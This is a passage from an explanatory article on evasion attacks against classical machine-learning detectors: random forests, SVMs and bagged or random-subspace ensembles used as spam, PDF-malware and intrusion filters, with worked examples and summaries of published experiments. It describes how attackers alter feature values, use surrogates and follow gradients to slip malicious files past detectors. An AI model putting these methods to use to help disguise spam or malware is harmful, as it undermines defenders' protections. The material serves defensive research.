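# How Random Forests, Support Vector Machines and Bagged Classifiers Hold Up Against Feature-Level Evasion Attacks

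## The three classifiers, evasion attacks and the measures of damage

Spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors often turn each email, file or connection into a row of numbers, called its features. A classifier trained on labelled rows then labels each new row malicious or benign. Three common kinds of classifier are the support vector machine (SVM), the random forest, and the bagged ensemble, which trains one learning method many times on slightly different data and takes a vote. All three depend on new rows resembling the training rows, and people who send spam or malware have good reason to break that resemblance. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, they change the feature values of a malicious row until the classifier labels it benign.

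*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early evasion attacks to 1988 and to work on linear spam filters in 2004. Methods that also work on non-linear classifiers followed in 2013.

### How each classifier reaches a decision

Six invented emails are enough to show the differences. "Sales words" and "office words" count words from two fixed lists.

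| Email | Links | Sales words | Office words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | benign |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | benign |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | benign |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | malicious |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | malicious |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 | malicious |

A decision tree sorts rows by a series of threshold tests, usually on one feature at a time. The training algorithm finds the test that best separates the two classes, splits the rows there, and repeats the search on each part. In this example, every malicious email has at least three links and every benign one has at most one, so a tree with the single test "more than 2 links" classifies all six correctly. No single test on sales words can do this, because email 5 has as few of them as emails 1 and 3. Office words fail too, because emails 3 and 6 have the same number. A tree's output can change only when a feature crosses a threshold, so cutting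 email 4 from three links to two flips its label, but cutting email 5 from five links to three does not.

Trees are also unstable: a small change in the training rows can produce a very different tree. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, used this instability to improve accuracy. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", builds many new training tables, each the same size as the original, by drawing rows at random with replacement. In each new table, some rows appear several times and about a third of the original rows are missing. Bagging trains one classifier on each table and lets the classifiers vote. On the classification data sets that Breiman tried, bagged trees made between 6% and 77% fewer errors than single trees. Stable learners, whose output barely changes with the training rows, gained nothing and could get slightly worse.

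Three resamples of the email table might contain emails 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6; emails 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6; and emails 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6. In each, links are the only feature that separates the classes with one test, so all three trees test links, with thresholds of 2, 2.5 and 2.5. If an attacker cuts email 4 from three links to two, all three votes flip, so the ensemble is no harder for this attacker to evade than a single tree. Other resamples would do better. In one that omits email 5, for instance, sales words also separate the classes, and a tree trained on it may use them.

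Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, varied the features instead of the rows. Each tree is trained on all the rows but only a random subset of the columns (half of them, in Ho's main comparison with single trees). In the email example, three trees each use one column and one test: more than 2 links, more than 2 sales words, and fewer than 2 office words. The sales-word tree misclassifies email 5 and the office-word tree misclassifies email 6, but the majority vote is correct on all six emails. A row's vote share is the fraction of ensemble members that label it malicious. Email 4 has a vote share of 3/3, emails 5 and 6 have 2/3, and the benign emails have 0.

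Ho pointed out that a tree gives the same label to rows that differ only in features it was not trained on. This makes evasion harder. Cutting email 4 to two links now removes only one of its three malicious votes, so it stays malicious until the attacker changes another feature too. Email 5 is easier to disguise because it starts with only two malicious votes, and raising its office words from 0 to 2 removes one of them, which is enough to change its label.

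A random forest combines the two kinds of randomness. In the simplest version tested in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), each tree gets its own resample of the rows, and each split considers only a small random group of features. One of Breiman's two settings for the group size gives two of the three features in the email table, so about a third of the trees cannot use links at their first split. Because each split draws a new group, a deep tree can end up testing a large share of all the features, so more of them can affect its prediction.

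Breiman also derived a bound on a forest's error rate:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, which with two classes is the average share of correct votes minus the average share of wrong ones, and ρ is the average correlation between trees. If the trees are right 90% of the time on average, s is 0.8. A correlation of 0.2 then gives a bound of about 11%, and a correlation of 0.05 gives about 3%. Breiman thought the bound was likely to be loose, but it explains why random forests are designed to make their trees differ. The bound applies to new rows from the same source as the training rows, so it does not cover rows that an attacker has altered, which come from a different distribution.

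An SVM has no votes. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, described a classifier that draws one boundary between the classes and places it so that the gap to the nearest training rows on either side, the margin, is as wide as possible. In the linear case the score of a row x is g(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the sign of the score decides the label. For the six emails the widest-margin solution is

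g = (links + sales words − office words − 2) / 3

Email 3 scores −1 and email 4 scores +1. They are the support vectors, the rows that fix the boundary, and the straight-line distance between them equals the margin, 2/|w| = √12, or about 3.46. Removing the other four emails would not move the boundary. Cutting one link from email 4 lowers its score from 1 to 0.67, so the SVM still classifies it as malicious.

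Real data seldom separate so cleanly. The soft-margin SVM therefore lets some training rows fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a penalty that a constant C sets. For curved boundaries the SVM uses a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two rows are:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

The sum runs over the support vectors xᵢ, where αᵢ is the weight of each vector and yᵢ is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. The common RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), is 1 for identical rows and shrinks towards 0 with distance. For emails 3 and 4, with γ = 0.1, it is about 0.30. Far from every support vector, all the terms shrink towards 0 and the score approaches b, so the classifier still produces a label even though it has no nearby training data to support it.

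SVMs can also be bagged, though the benefit is less obvious. About 42% of resamples of the email table contain both email 3 and email 4, and all of these produce exactly the same linear boundary. The boundaries can vary more when the table is larger and has many support vectors.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker can do

An evasion attack changes an input after training, while a poisoning attack changes the training data. To poison the email filter, an attacker would add link-heavy emails labelled "benign" to the training table; to evade it, the attacker would trim the links from the email they want to get through. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) uses the older terms "exploratory" for attacks that leave the learning process untouched and "causative" for those that interfere with it. The distinction matters for bagging in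 particular, which *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2011) found promising against poisoning. That finding does not carry over to evasion, because the training data then contains no poisoned rows for bagging to dilute.

The usual way to write down an evasion attack comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013. Starting from a malicious row x⁰, the attacker looks for the row x that

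minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is some distance and d_max is the attack budget. Merely crossing the boundary would already count as evasion. But a row that only just crosses is easy to catch again with a slightly stricter threshold, so a sensible attacker pushes the score as low as the budget allows.

How the attacker searches depends on the classifier. An SVM with a common kernel has a smooth score, so the attacker can use its slope to choose which features to change and in which direction. A forest's vote share changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the attacker needs another search method.

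Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The 2014 framework of Biggio and colleagues divides this knowledge into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives, such as labels for rows the attacker submits. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attack assumes full knowledge, a black-box attack assumes little or none beyond being able to send queries, and gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker who knows the features but not the trained model can collect similar data and train a surrogate on it. Labels obtained from the real classifier make the surrogate a closer copy. The attacker then crafts rows that evade the surrogate and uses them against the real classifier, which is called a transfer attack. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that surrogates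 let an attacker evade SVMs reliably without precise knowledge of their decision function.

It also matters which model the attack targeted. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and call for tests with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. With ensembles, it is easy to make the mistake of testing only a weak attack. If a researcher crafts rows against a single SVM and then feeds them to a bag of SVMs, the result measures how well the attack transfers to the bag. An attacker who targets the bag directly may do much better.

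The budget needs a unit. Four distances are common, all of them computed from the differences between the original row and the altered one:

- L0 is the number of features changed.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change.

Two different changes take email 4 across the linear SVM's boundary, and both leave it with a score of −1/3:

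| Change to email 4 | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 more office words | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 link fewer, 1 sales word fewer, 2 more office words | 3 | 4 | 2.45 | 2 |

An attacker who may alter only one feature can make the change in the upper row but not the one below it. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2 can make the lower change but not the upper one. A classifier can therefore look robust under one distance and fragile under another, and budgets in different units can't be compared. Scale also matters, because one extra link and one extra byte of file size both count as a change of 1, so researchers often standardise the features first.

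Tabular data imposes further limits on the attacker. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list three: features may be binary or categorical, they may be correlated, and some are outside the attacker's control. An attack that ignores such limits may produce a row that doesn't correspond to any working email or network connection.

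For a given budget, the direction of a change to the features matters a lot. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares optimised changes with random noise of the same L∞ size on network-traffic data. One of the targets is XGBoost, an ensemble that adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. At a budget of 0.50 in standardised units, the optimised attack evaded XGBoost 64.7% of the time and random noise 26.1%. The gap was widest, at 52 percentage points, at a budget of 0.10. Breiman's description of random forests as relatively robust to outliers and noise may well be true, but it does not cover changes chosen to evade the classifier.

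### Measuring the damage

The detection rate is the share of malicious rows that the classifier flags, and the evasion rate is the share it misses. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign rows it flags. Accuracy is the share of all rows it labels correctly. All four depend on the threshold, the score at which the classifier starts flagging.

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It therefore does not depend on any one threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious row scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

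Much of that area lies at false positive rates too high for a usable detector. A mail filter that blocks 40% of legitimate mail is useless however much spam it stops. In their spam experiments, Biggio and colleagues therefore count only the area between false positive rates of 0 and 0.1, so the best possible value is 0.1.

Suppose an ensemble flags every row with a vote share of at least 0.50, and the test data contain 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious rows:

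| Rows | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 900 at 0.10, 90 at 0.40, 10 at 0.60 | unchanged |
| Malicious | 950 at 0.90, 50 at 0.30 | 250 at 0.90, 700 at 0.35, 50 at 0.30 |

Before the attack, the ensemble flags 10 benign rows and 950 malicious ones, so its FPR is 1%, its detection rate is 95% and its accuracy is 97% (1,940 of 2,000 rows correct). Its AUC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, because the 950 malicious rows at 0.90 score higher than every benign row and the 50 at 0.30 score higher than 900 of the 1,000 benign rows.

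The attack then moves 700 malicious rows from 0.90 to 0.35:

| Measure | Before | Attack, threshold 0.50 | Attack, threshold 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 25% | 95% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 62% | 92.5% |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| AUC for FPR 0 to 0.1 (maximum 0.1) | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The ensemble now misses three quarters of the malicious rows, yet the AUC still looks excellent at 0.925 because the altered rows still score higher than the 900 benign rows at 0.10, which dominate the average. The altered rows now score lower than the other 100 benign rows, which are the ones that matter at a low FPR, so the restricted AUC loses about three quarters of its value.

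One weakness of accuracy is that it depends on the mix of classes. With 99,000 benign rows and 1,000 malicious ones at the same vote shares, the attack would lower accuracy from 99.0% to 98.3%, although the detection rate would fall just as far as before.

The FPR stays at 1% because it depends only on the benign rows and the threshold, and the attack changed neither. The same is true of any attack that alters only malicious rows after training, so an unchanged FPR under such an attack is not evidence of robustness.

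The FPR can still rise if the defender reacts. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 recovers the 700 altered rows and brings detection back to 95%, but it also flags the 90 benign rows at 0.40, so the FPR rises from 1% to 10%. With 99,000 benign rows, that increases false alarms from 990 to 9,900. The size of the increase depends on how far the attacker moved the altered rows past the boundary. If they had scored 0.45, a threshold of 0.42 would have caught them all with no extra false positives, which gives attackers a practical reason to go well past the boundary. Retraining can also increase false positives. If the defender adds the altered rows to the training table as malicious, the new classifier may extend its malicious region into places where benign rows also lie.

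An attacker can also raise the FPR by altering benign rows to make the detector a nuisance. Pushing the scores of 50 of the benign rows from 0.40 to 0.60 would raise the FPR to 6% at the original threshold. Attackers who only want their own spam delivered have little reason to do this, and they seldom control other people's mail.

Performance on clean data does not show which classifier will best withstand an attack. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs and logistic regression models, another kind of linear classifier, with four feature sets each, and tested them on 10,000 emails. Without an attack, the eight models performed very similarly. The simulated attacker, who had perfect knowledge of each model, then inserted or disguised a growing number of words in every spam email. The restricted AUC fell at very different speeds and reached zero after 30 to 50 words, depending on the model.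 Logistic regression with 20,000 features held up best.

### Why many members might help

Ensembles are appealing because an attacker has to change many votes. If 90 of 100 trees flag a row and the threshold is 0.50, the attacker has to flip at least 41 votes, and a change that flips one tree's vote may not flip another's. Recent defences still build on this idea. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) combines feature selection, extra training rows with small perturbations, and a random choice among classifiers. Attacks on this combination succeeded substantially less often than attacks on a single SVM, and removing any one of the three components weakened the defence.

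However, the argument requires members that fail on different changes, and the three bagged trees all failed on the same one because they all tested links. Even training each tree on a random subset of features gives limited protection. If each tree uses a random half of many features, changing one feature leaves about half the trees unaffected, but changing three leaves only about one in eight unaffected.

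Multimodal biometric systems, which check several traits of a person, rest on the same belief that an attacker must fool every component, but Biggio and colleagues found that fooling one can be enough. They combined a fingerprint matcher and a face matcher, at a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. A simulated perfect copy of the face alone raised the share of accepted impostors to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone raised it to about 70%. They acknowledge that perfect copies are a pessimistic assumption, and results for two matchers may not carry over to a forest of a hundred trees.

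It is therefore still a hypothesis that an ensemble whose members rely on different rows or features takes a larger change to evade than a single classifier. A fair test compares the two at the same FPR and attack budget, using an attack aimed at the ensemble itself.

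## A spam filter: does bagging make a linear SVM harder to evade?

In 2006, Perdisci, Gu and Lee built an intrusion detector from several SVMs, each modelling normal network traffic with different features (*Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*). An attacker would have to evade several models at once, which they called "intuitively harder than evading just one model".

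In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) questioned this claim. Nobody had investigated it in depth, and work on biometric systems had already produced evidence against it. They thought ensembles might help for another reason, related to the weights of a linear classifier, and tested this idea on a spam filter. The experiments extend their conference paper, *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010).

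### Spreading the weights

Kolcz and Teo (2009) gave the reason in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. A linear classifier gives its largest weights to the features that best separate the classes in the training data. Spammers can guess many of these features, and changing a few of them may be enough to evade the filter. Kolcz and Teo therefore proposed keeping the weights as even as possible, so that the attacker has to change more features. Globerson and Roweis had already warned against putting too much weight on any single feature, and had modified the SVM's training algorithm so that the classifier could withstand the deletion of features.

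Suppose a filter has five yes/no features and flags a message when the weights of the features present add up to more than 4. A spam message contains all five, and the attacker deletes the one with the largest weight first:

| Weights | All five present | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

With uneven weights, one deletion gets the message through. With even weights it takes three. In general, no single change can lower the score by more than the largest absolute weight, so the attacker needs at least

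(score − threshold) / largest absolute weight

changes. That gives 4/4 = 1 for the uneven weights and 4/1.6 = 2.5, so three, for the even ones.

Spreading the weights evenly can make the filter less accurate, though. A message with the strong feature and one weak feature scores 5 under the uneven weights and 3.2 under the even ones. If messages like that are usually spam, the evenly weighted filter misses them even when no attacker has altered them.

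Kolcz and Teo trained several linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and averaged them to even out the weights. Classifiers that lack the strongest features must put weight on weaker ones. Biggio and colleagues noticed that this is nearly the same as Ho's random subspace method, and wondered whether bagging might have a similar effect. Their argument for bagging was looser. Each resample omits some training emails, which may reduce the average weight of the features that are most useful on the full training set. They could not derive this effect mathematically, so they measured it.

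### One boundary, however many members

Averaging the scores of L linear classifiers gives

g(x) = (1/L) Σⱼ (wʲ·x + bʲ) = w̄·x + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the members' weights and constants. The result is itself a linear classifier with a single straight boundary. It costs no more to run than one SVM, but it also gives the attacker only one boundary to cross.

For example, two members might both use the threshold of 4, one with weights (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the other, trained without the first feature, with weights (0, 2, 2, 2, 2). Their average is (2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), so the message with all five features now takes three deletions to disguise, as it did with even weights. However, the attacker does not have to evade both members. Deleting three of the last four features lowers the average score to 3.5, so the message gets through even though the first member still scores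 it 5 and would have flagged it alone.

Bagging a linear SVM in this way therefore moves the boundary without adding a second one, so it can help only if the new boundary is better placed. A majority vote over the members' labels would be different, because its boundary can have several pieces.

### The email data and the attack

The TREC 2007 corpus contains 75,419 real emails from April to July 2007, about two thirds of them spam. Biggio and colleagues trained on the first 20,000 in chronological order and tested on the next 20,000. They selected the 20,000 most informative words from the training emails and gave each email one yes/no feature per word, recording whether the email contains it.

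They trained a linear SVM and a logistic regression model on these rows, then built ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 members from each. For bagging, they drew resamples 30%, 50% or 100% the size of the training set. For the random subspace method, they trained each member on 30%, 50% or 80% of the words. They repeated each random construction five times and averaged the results.

The worst-case attacker knows every weight and may change up to n_max words in each spam email:

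1. Sort the words by absolute weight, largest first.
2. If the next word is present and has a positive weight, which counts towards spam, delete it.
3. If it is absent and has a negative weight, insert it.
4. Otherwise, leave it alone at no cost to the budget.
5. Continue down the list until the budget or the list runs out.

Suppose the filter with weights (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) also has a sixth word with weight −2, which the message lacks. An attacker limited to two changes deletes the word with weight 4 and inserts the one with weight −2, lowering the score from 8 to 4 and then to 2. Each change to a yes/no feature shifts a linear score by a fixed amount regardless of the others, so no other pair of changes can do better than the two largest individual reductions.

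When the target is an ensemble, the attack uses the averaged weights, so it targets the ensemble itself. Biggio and colleagues changed the feature rows directly and did not rewrite any emails, so some altered rows may not correspond to workable messages.

To measure evenness, they first computed F(k), the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k largest weights. For n features, the evenness is

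E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all weights are equal. For the weights (4, 1, 1, 1, 1), the five cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, which add up to 3.75, so E = 0.5 × (5 − 3.75) = 0.625.

The performance measure is again the restricted AUC, which has a maximum of 0.1. Multiplying it by ten gives the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1. A score of 0.0993 therefore means the filter catches 99.3% of spam on average while blocking at most 10% of legitimate mail.

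### Results on word features

Without an attack, there was little to choose between the models. The ranges below cover the nine versions of each ensemble:

| Classifier | Restricted AUC, no attack | Evenness E |
|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 0.0993 | 0.233 |
| Bagged SVMs | 0.0995–0.0997 | 0.252–0.274 |
| Random-subspace SVMs | 0.0992–0.0994 | 0.192–0.251 |
| Single logistic regression | 0.0994 | 0.309 |
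| Bagged logistic regression | 0.0996–0.0997 | 0.330–0.346 |
| Random-subspace logistic regression | 0.0996 | 0.258–0.342 |

Under the worst-case attack, bagging always improved on the single classifier for both the SVM and logistic regression, and smaller resamples worked better. The random subspace method never improved the SVM. It slightly improved logistic regression, except when the ensemble had only five members.

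Classifiers with more even weights were usually more robust, as Kolcz and Teo had predicted, but the random-subspace SVMs were an exception. Several had slightly more even weights than the single SVM but resisted the attack no better. This may be because E is calculated from all 20,000 weights, while the attacker uses only the largest ones. An ensemble can raise E by spreading weight among thousands of minor words without much changing the weights of the words most useful to the attacker.

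The gains were also limited, because every model's score fell to zero as the budget grew. At zero, even a filter set to block 10% of legitimate mail would catch none of the altered spam. For logistic regression, changing fewer than 20 words from a vocabulary of 20,000 lowered the score to 0.08, with or without an ensemble.

Since the ensemble is a single linear classifier, training one SVM might produce even weights directly. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, did this by changing the penalty on an SVM's weights. Instead of penalising their L2 length, as a standard SVM does, an infinity-norm SVM penalises the largest absolute weight, which pushes the weights towards equal size.

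The attacker's budget determines the choice of penalty. If the L1 size of the change is at most d, a linear classifier's score can fall by at most d × max|wᵢ|, so the defender should keep the largest weight small. For an L2 budget the limit is d × |w|, and the standard SVM already controls |w|. Demontis and colleagues relied on an earlier proof that, under mild conditions, training against the worst bounded changes to the training rows is equivalent to adding the matching penalty. They regarded the earlier arguments for even weights as heuristic, because those arguments did not establish when even weights are the best choice.

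On TREC 2007 emails with 200 word features, the infinity-norm SVM lost performance more gradually than the standard SVM as the number of changed words grew. The experiment did not include bagged SVMs, so it doesn't show whether bagging or the infinity norm works better. But it suggests that a defender who wants evenly spread weights may not need an ensemble.

### SpamAssassin's rules

Biggio and colleagues repeated the test on SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that applies several hundred yes/no rules, adds up the weights of those that match and compares the total with a threshold. A learning algorithm produces the initial weights, which the developers then adjust by hand because they do not consider them reliable enough.

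The experiment used the 549 rules that fired on at least one email in the corpus. Nine of them are based on the output of a built-in text classifier and are far more informative than the rest. The first 10,000 emails trained this text classifier, the next 20,000 trained the SVM and logistic regression models that set the rule weights, and another 20,000 formed the test set.

| Weights | Restricted AUC, no attack | Evenness E |
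|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's defaults | 0.0974 | 0.601 |
| Single SVM | 0.0983 | 0.147 |
| Bagged SVMs | 0.0983–0.0985 | 0.126–0.162 |
| Random-subspace SVMs | 0.0952–0.0982 | 0.177–0.434 |
| Single logistic regression | 0.0984 | 0.200 |
| Bagged logistic regression | 0.0977–0.0983 | 0.190–0.206 |
| Random-subspace logistic regression | 0.0971–0.0983 | 0.213–0.287 |

Here the ranking of the two ensemble methods reversed. Bagging barely changed the evenness of the weights or the robustness. The random subspace method almost always improved robustness under the worst-case attack, with the largest improvement for the SVM.

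The nine strong rules probably explain the reversal. Every bagged SVM trains on all nine and gives them large weights, so the average does too. In the random subspace method, each SVM trains on 30% of the rules, so it gets fewer than three of the nine on average and has to rely on other rules. Feature sampling was also important in SVM ensembles that detect malicious PDF files. With word features, the single classifiers' weights were already more even, so the random subspace method had less to correct.

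This robustness came with some loss of accuracy when there was no attack. The least accurate random-subspace SVM, which had ten members with 30% of the rules each, scored 0.0952 without an attack, against 0.0983 for the single SVM. Averaged over the low false-positive range, that means missing 4.8% of spam instead of 1.7%. SpamAssassin's default weights showed a similar trade-off. They were less accurate than the learned weights on clean mail but much more robust than the single or bagged classifiers in the worst case. The random-subspace ensembles matched and sometimes beat the default weights when the attacker could change many rules.

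### Attackers who know less

Few spammers know the exact weights, so Biggio and colleagues also simulated two weaker attackers. For the one with partial knowledge, they sorted the features by weight, then swapped up to half as many random pairs as there were features. For the "random" attacker, they shuffled the whole list. Both attackers still know whether each feature counts towards spam or against it, and they delete only the first kind and insert only the second.

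Attackers who knew less had to change many more words. To lower logistic regression's score to 0.08 on the word features, an attacker had to change fewer than 20 words in the worst case, more than 60 if partly informed, and more than 400 if choosing words at random.

These tests used ensembles of ten classifiers, each trained on half of the rows or half of the features. On word features, both methods slightly improved logistic regression. Bagging improved the SVM against both weaker attackers. The random subspace method, which had never helped the SVM in the worst case, helped it against the random attacker but not against the partly informed one.

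On SpamAssassin's rules, only the random subspace method with the SVM gave a significant improvement. The default weights lost their advantage here, as single learned classifiers did about as well against the partly informed attacker and better against the random one. Evenly spread weights protect a filter by leaving no especially valuable rules to target, which helps less if the attacker does not know which rules carry the most weight.

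### Ensembles with more than one boundary

An ensemble can force an attacker to evade several classifiers if it combines their outputs non-linearly. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, used an OR rule, which flags an email if any of the classifiers does. They chose it because a weighted sum of linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier.

In the five-feature example, suppose one member flags any message with the strong feature and another flags any message with at least three of the four weak ones. The attacker must now delete the strong feature and two weak ones, which takes three changes instead of one. But the OR rule also flags messages with three weak features and no strong one, which the original filter would score at 3 and let through. The FPR rises if any legitimate messages have this combination.

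Biggio and colleagues combined SpamAssassin's text classifier with either two or ten linear SVMs, each using a separate random subset of the other 541 rules. An attacker who could switch off one rule per email raised the share of missed spam to about 70% for a single SVM trained on all the rules, and to between 35% and 45% for the ensembles. Without an attack, the ensembles missed more spam than the single SVM and flagged more legitimate mail. Because the ensembles had higher false positive rates, some of their advantage under attack may reflect a greater tendency to flag email.

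The same work also tested the effect of adding new features to a filter, as SpamAssassin's developers do when they write new rules. The filter started with 119 rules and gained 100 at a time. When the attacker kept using changes designed for the previous set, the new rules caught most of the spam that had evaded the old ones. The filter still computes a linear sum, but the new rules add evidence that the attacker has not yet dealt with, which bagging cannot do because it resamples the same training table.

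Another option is to keep the members separate and hide which one is in use. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained 100 linear SVMs on bootstrap samples of 1,000 emails each, which gave them 100 sets of weights for SpamAssassin's rules. The filter picks one set at random, and the attacker knows all 100 sets but not which one the filter picked.

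They explained the benefit with an example of two equally likely boundaries. Evading the detector earns the attacker 5 points. A small change to the message uses up 3 points and crosses only one boundary, while a large change uses up 6 and crosses both. An attacker who knew that the easier boundary was in use would make the small change and come out 2 points ahead. Without that knowledge, the small change earns only 2.5 points on average, less than it uses, and the large change also uses more than it can earn, so the attacker does better to leave the message alone. The deterrent fails if evasion is worth 7 points, because the large change then gets past both boundaries and leaves the attacker 1 point ahead. Using boundaries that differ more may make the attacker's choice harder, but too much randomness can leave the filter with a poor classifier.

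## SVM detectors of malicious PDF files, alone and in ensembles

A PDF file consists of linked objects, and keywords in the file indicate what each object is. The format can carry scripts and whole programs, which makes it useful for spreading malware. One way to detect malicious PDFs is to count how often each keyword occurs and train an SVM on the counts.

Biggio and colleagues attacked an SVM detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, using a method that works on any classifier with a smooth score. In *When a Tree Falls* (2016), Smutz and Stavrou tested ensembles of 100 SVMs on files made with this attack. These ensembles counted their members' votes, whereas the spam ensembles averaged their members' scores into a single linear boundary.

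### The distance to a linear boundary

Changing a row by δ changes a linear SVM's score by w·δ. The most that a change of size 1 can achieve is called the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*. To bring a malicious row's score down to zero, the attacker therefore needs a change of size

|g(x)| / ‖w‖*

The dual norm depends on how the attacker's budget measures size. Email 4 from the earlier example scores 1 under g = (links + sales words − office words − 2) / 3, so all three weights have an absolute value of 1/3:

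| Budget measured in | Dual norm of w | Smallest change that takes email 4 to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest absolute weight, 0.33 | 3 |
| L2 | straight-line length of w, 0.58 | 1.73 |
| L∞ | sum of absolute weights, 1 | 1 |

Removing one link and one sales word and adding one office word minimizes the L1, L2 and L∞ sizes of the change at once, but only because the weights are equally large. With unequal weights, an attacker with an L1 budget would change only the feature with the largest weight, one with an L2 budget would change each feature in proportion to its weight, and one with an L∞ budget would change every feature by the same amount.

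Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, while adding objects is fairly easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the counts rise but not fall. The attacker can then lower the score only by increasing features with negative weights, which count towards benign. The smallest L1 change needed to reach the boundary becomes the score divided by the absolute value of the most negative weight. Under the same constraint, email 4 needs three extra office words to reach the boundary and a fourth to cross it.

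### Descending a curved score

With an RBF kernel the best direction changes from place to place. The attacker finds it from the gradient of the score:

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ)

The score falls fastest in the direction opposite its gradient. Each malicious support vector contributes a step away from itself, and each benign one contributes a step towards itself. The exponential factor shrinks quickly with distance, so nearby support vectors largely determine the direction.

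The attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current row.
2. Take a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the row is now further than d_max from the original, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Stop when further steps hardly lower the score.

Keyword counts are whole numbers, so in practice the attack chooses the neighbouring row that best matches this direction and lowers the score.

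This procedure can fail where the score is flat. Suppose an RBF SVM has γ = 1, a constant b of 0.1, and two support vectors, benign email 3 and malicious email 4, each with weight 1. Email 6 is far from both. Its kernel value is less than one millionth for email 4 and even smaller for email 3, so it scores almost exactly 0.1 and the SVM flags it. The slight slope leads away from email 4, towards more links and more sales words. Following it moves email 6 further from the benign emails, and the score never drops below 0.1.

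If b were −0.1, the SVM would label the same flat region benign, and an attacker who reached it would need to make no further changes. Moving a row far from the training data therefore evades an SVM only if the SVM labels such rows benign.

Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second term to the attacker's objective. The attacker now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

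where the sum runs over n benign rows, h sets how far the influence of each one reaches, and λ sets the weight of the term. The sum is an estimate of how densely benign rows populate the area around x. With h = 10 and L1 distances, email 6 has an average density of 0.38, and removing one link raises it to 0.42. The new term thus has a usable slope where the SVM's score has none, and it leads towards rows that the SVM has learned to call benign.

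An attacker who works with a surrogate also benefits from moving malicious rows to where benign rows are common. The surrogate and the real classifier were trained on similar data, so they probably assign the same labels there. In regions without training data, their labels may differ, so a row that evades the surrogate may not evade the real classifier.

The density term has the disadvantage of making the attack's route less direct. Biggio and colleagues illustrated this with a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the term, the attack quickly turned a 3 into an image that the SVM classified as a 7, although it looked little like a 7. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the final image resembled a mixture of the two digits.

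### Evading the keyword detector

The PDF experiment used 500 malicious files from the public Contagio collection and 500 benign files from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into training and test sets of 500 files each, repeated this five times and averaged the results. Each training set yielded about 100 keywords. The researchers capped each keyword's count at 100 to limit the influence of outliers.

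The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to each malicious file. The evasion rate was measured at every limit from 0 to 50 added keywords, with the detector's threshold set to a false positive rate of 0.5%. If about half of the 500 test files were benign, this rate allows roughly one false positive, so the threshold depended on very few files.

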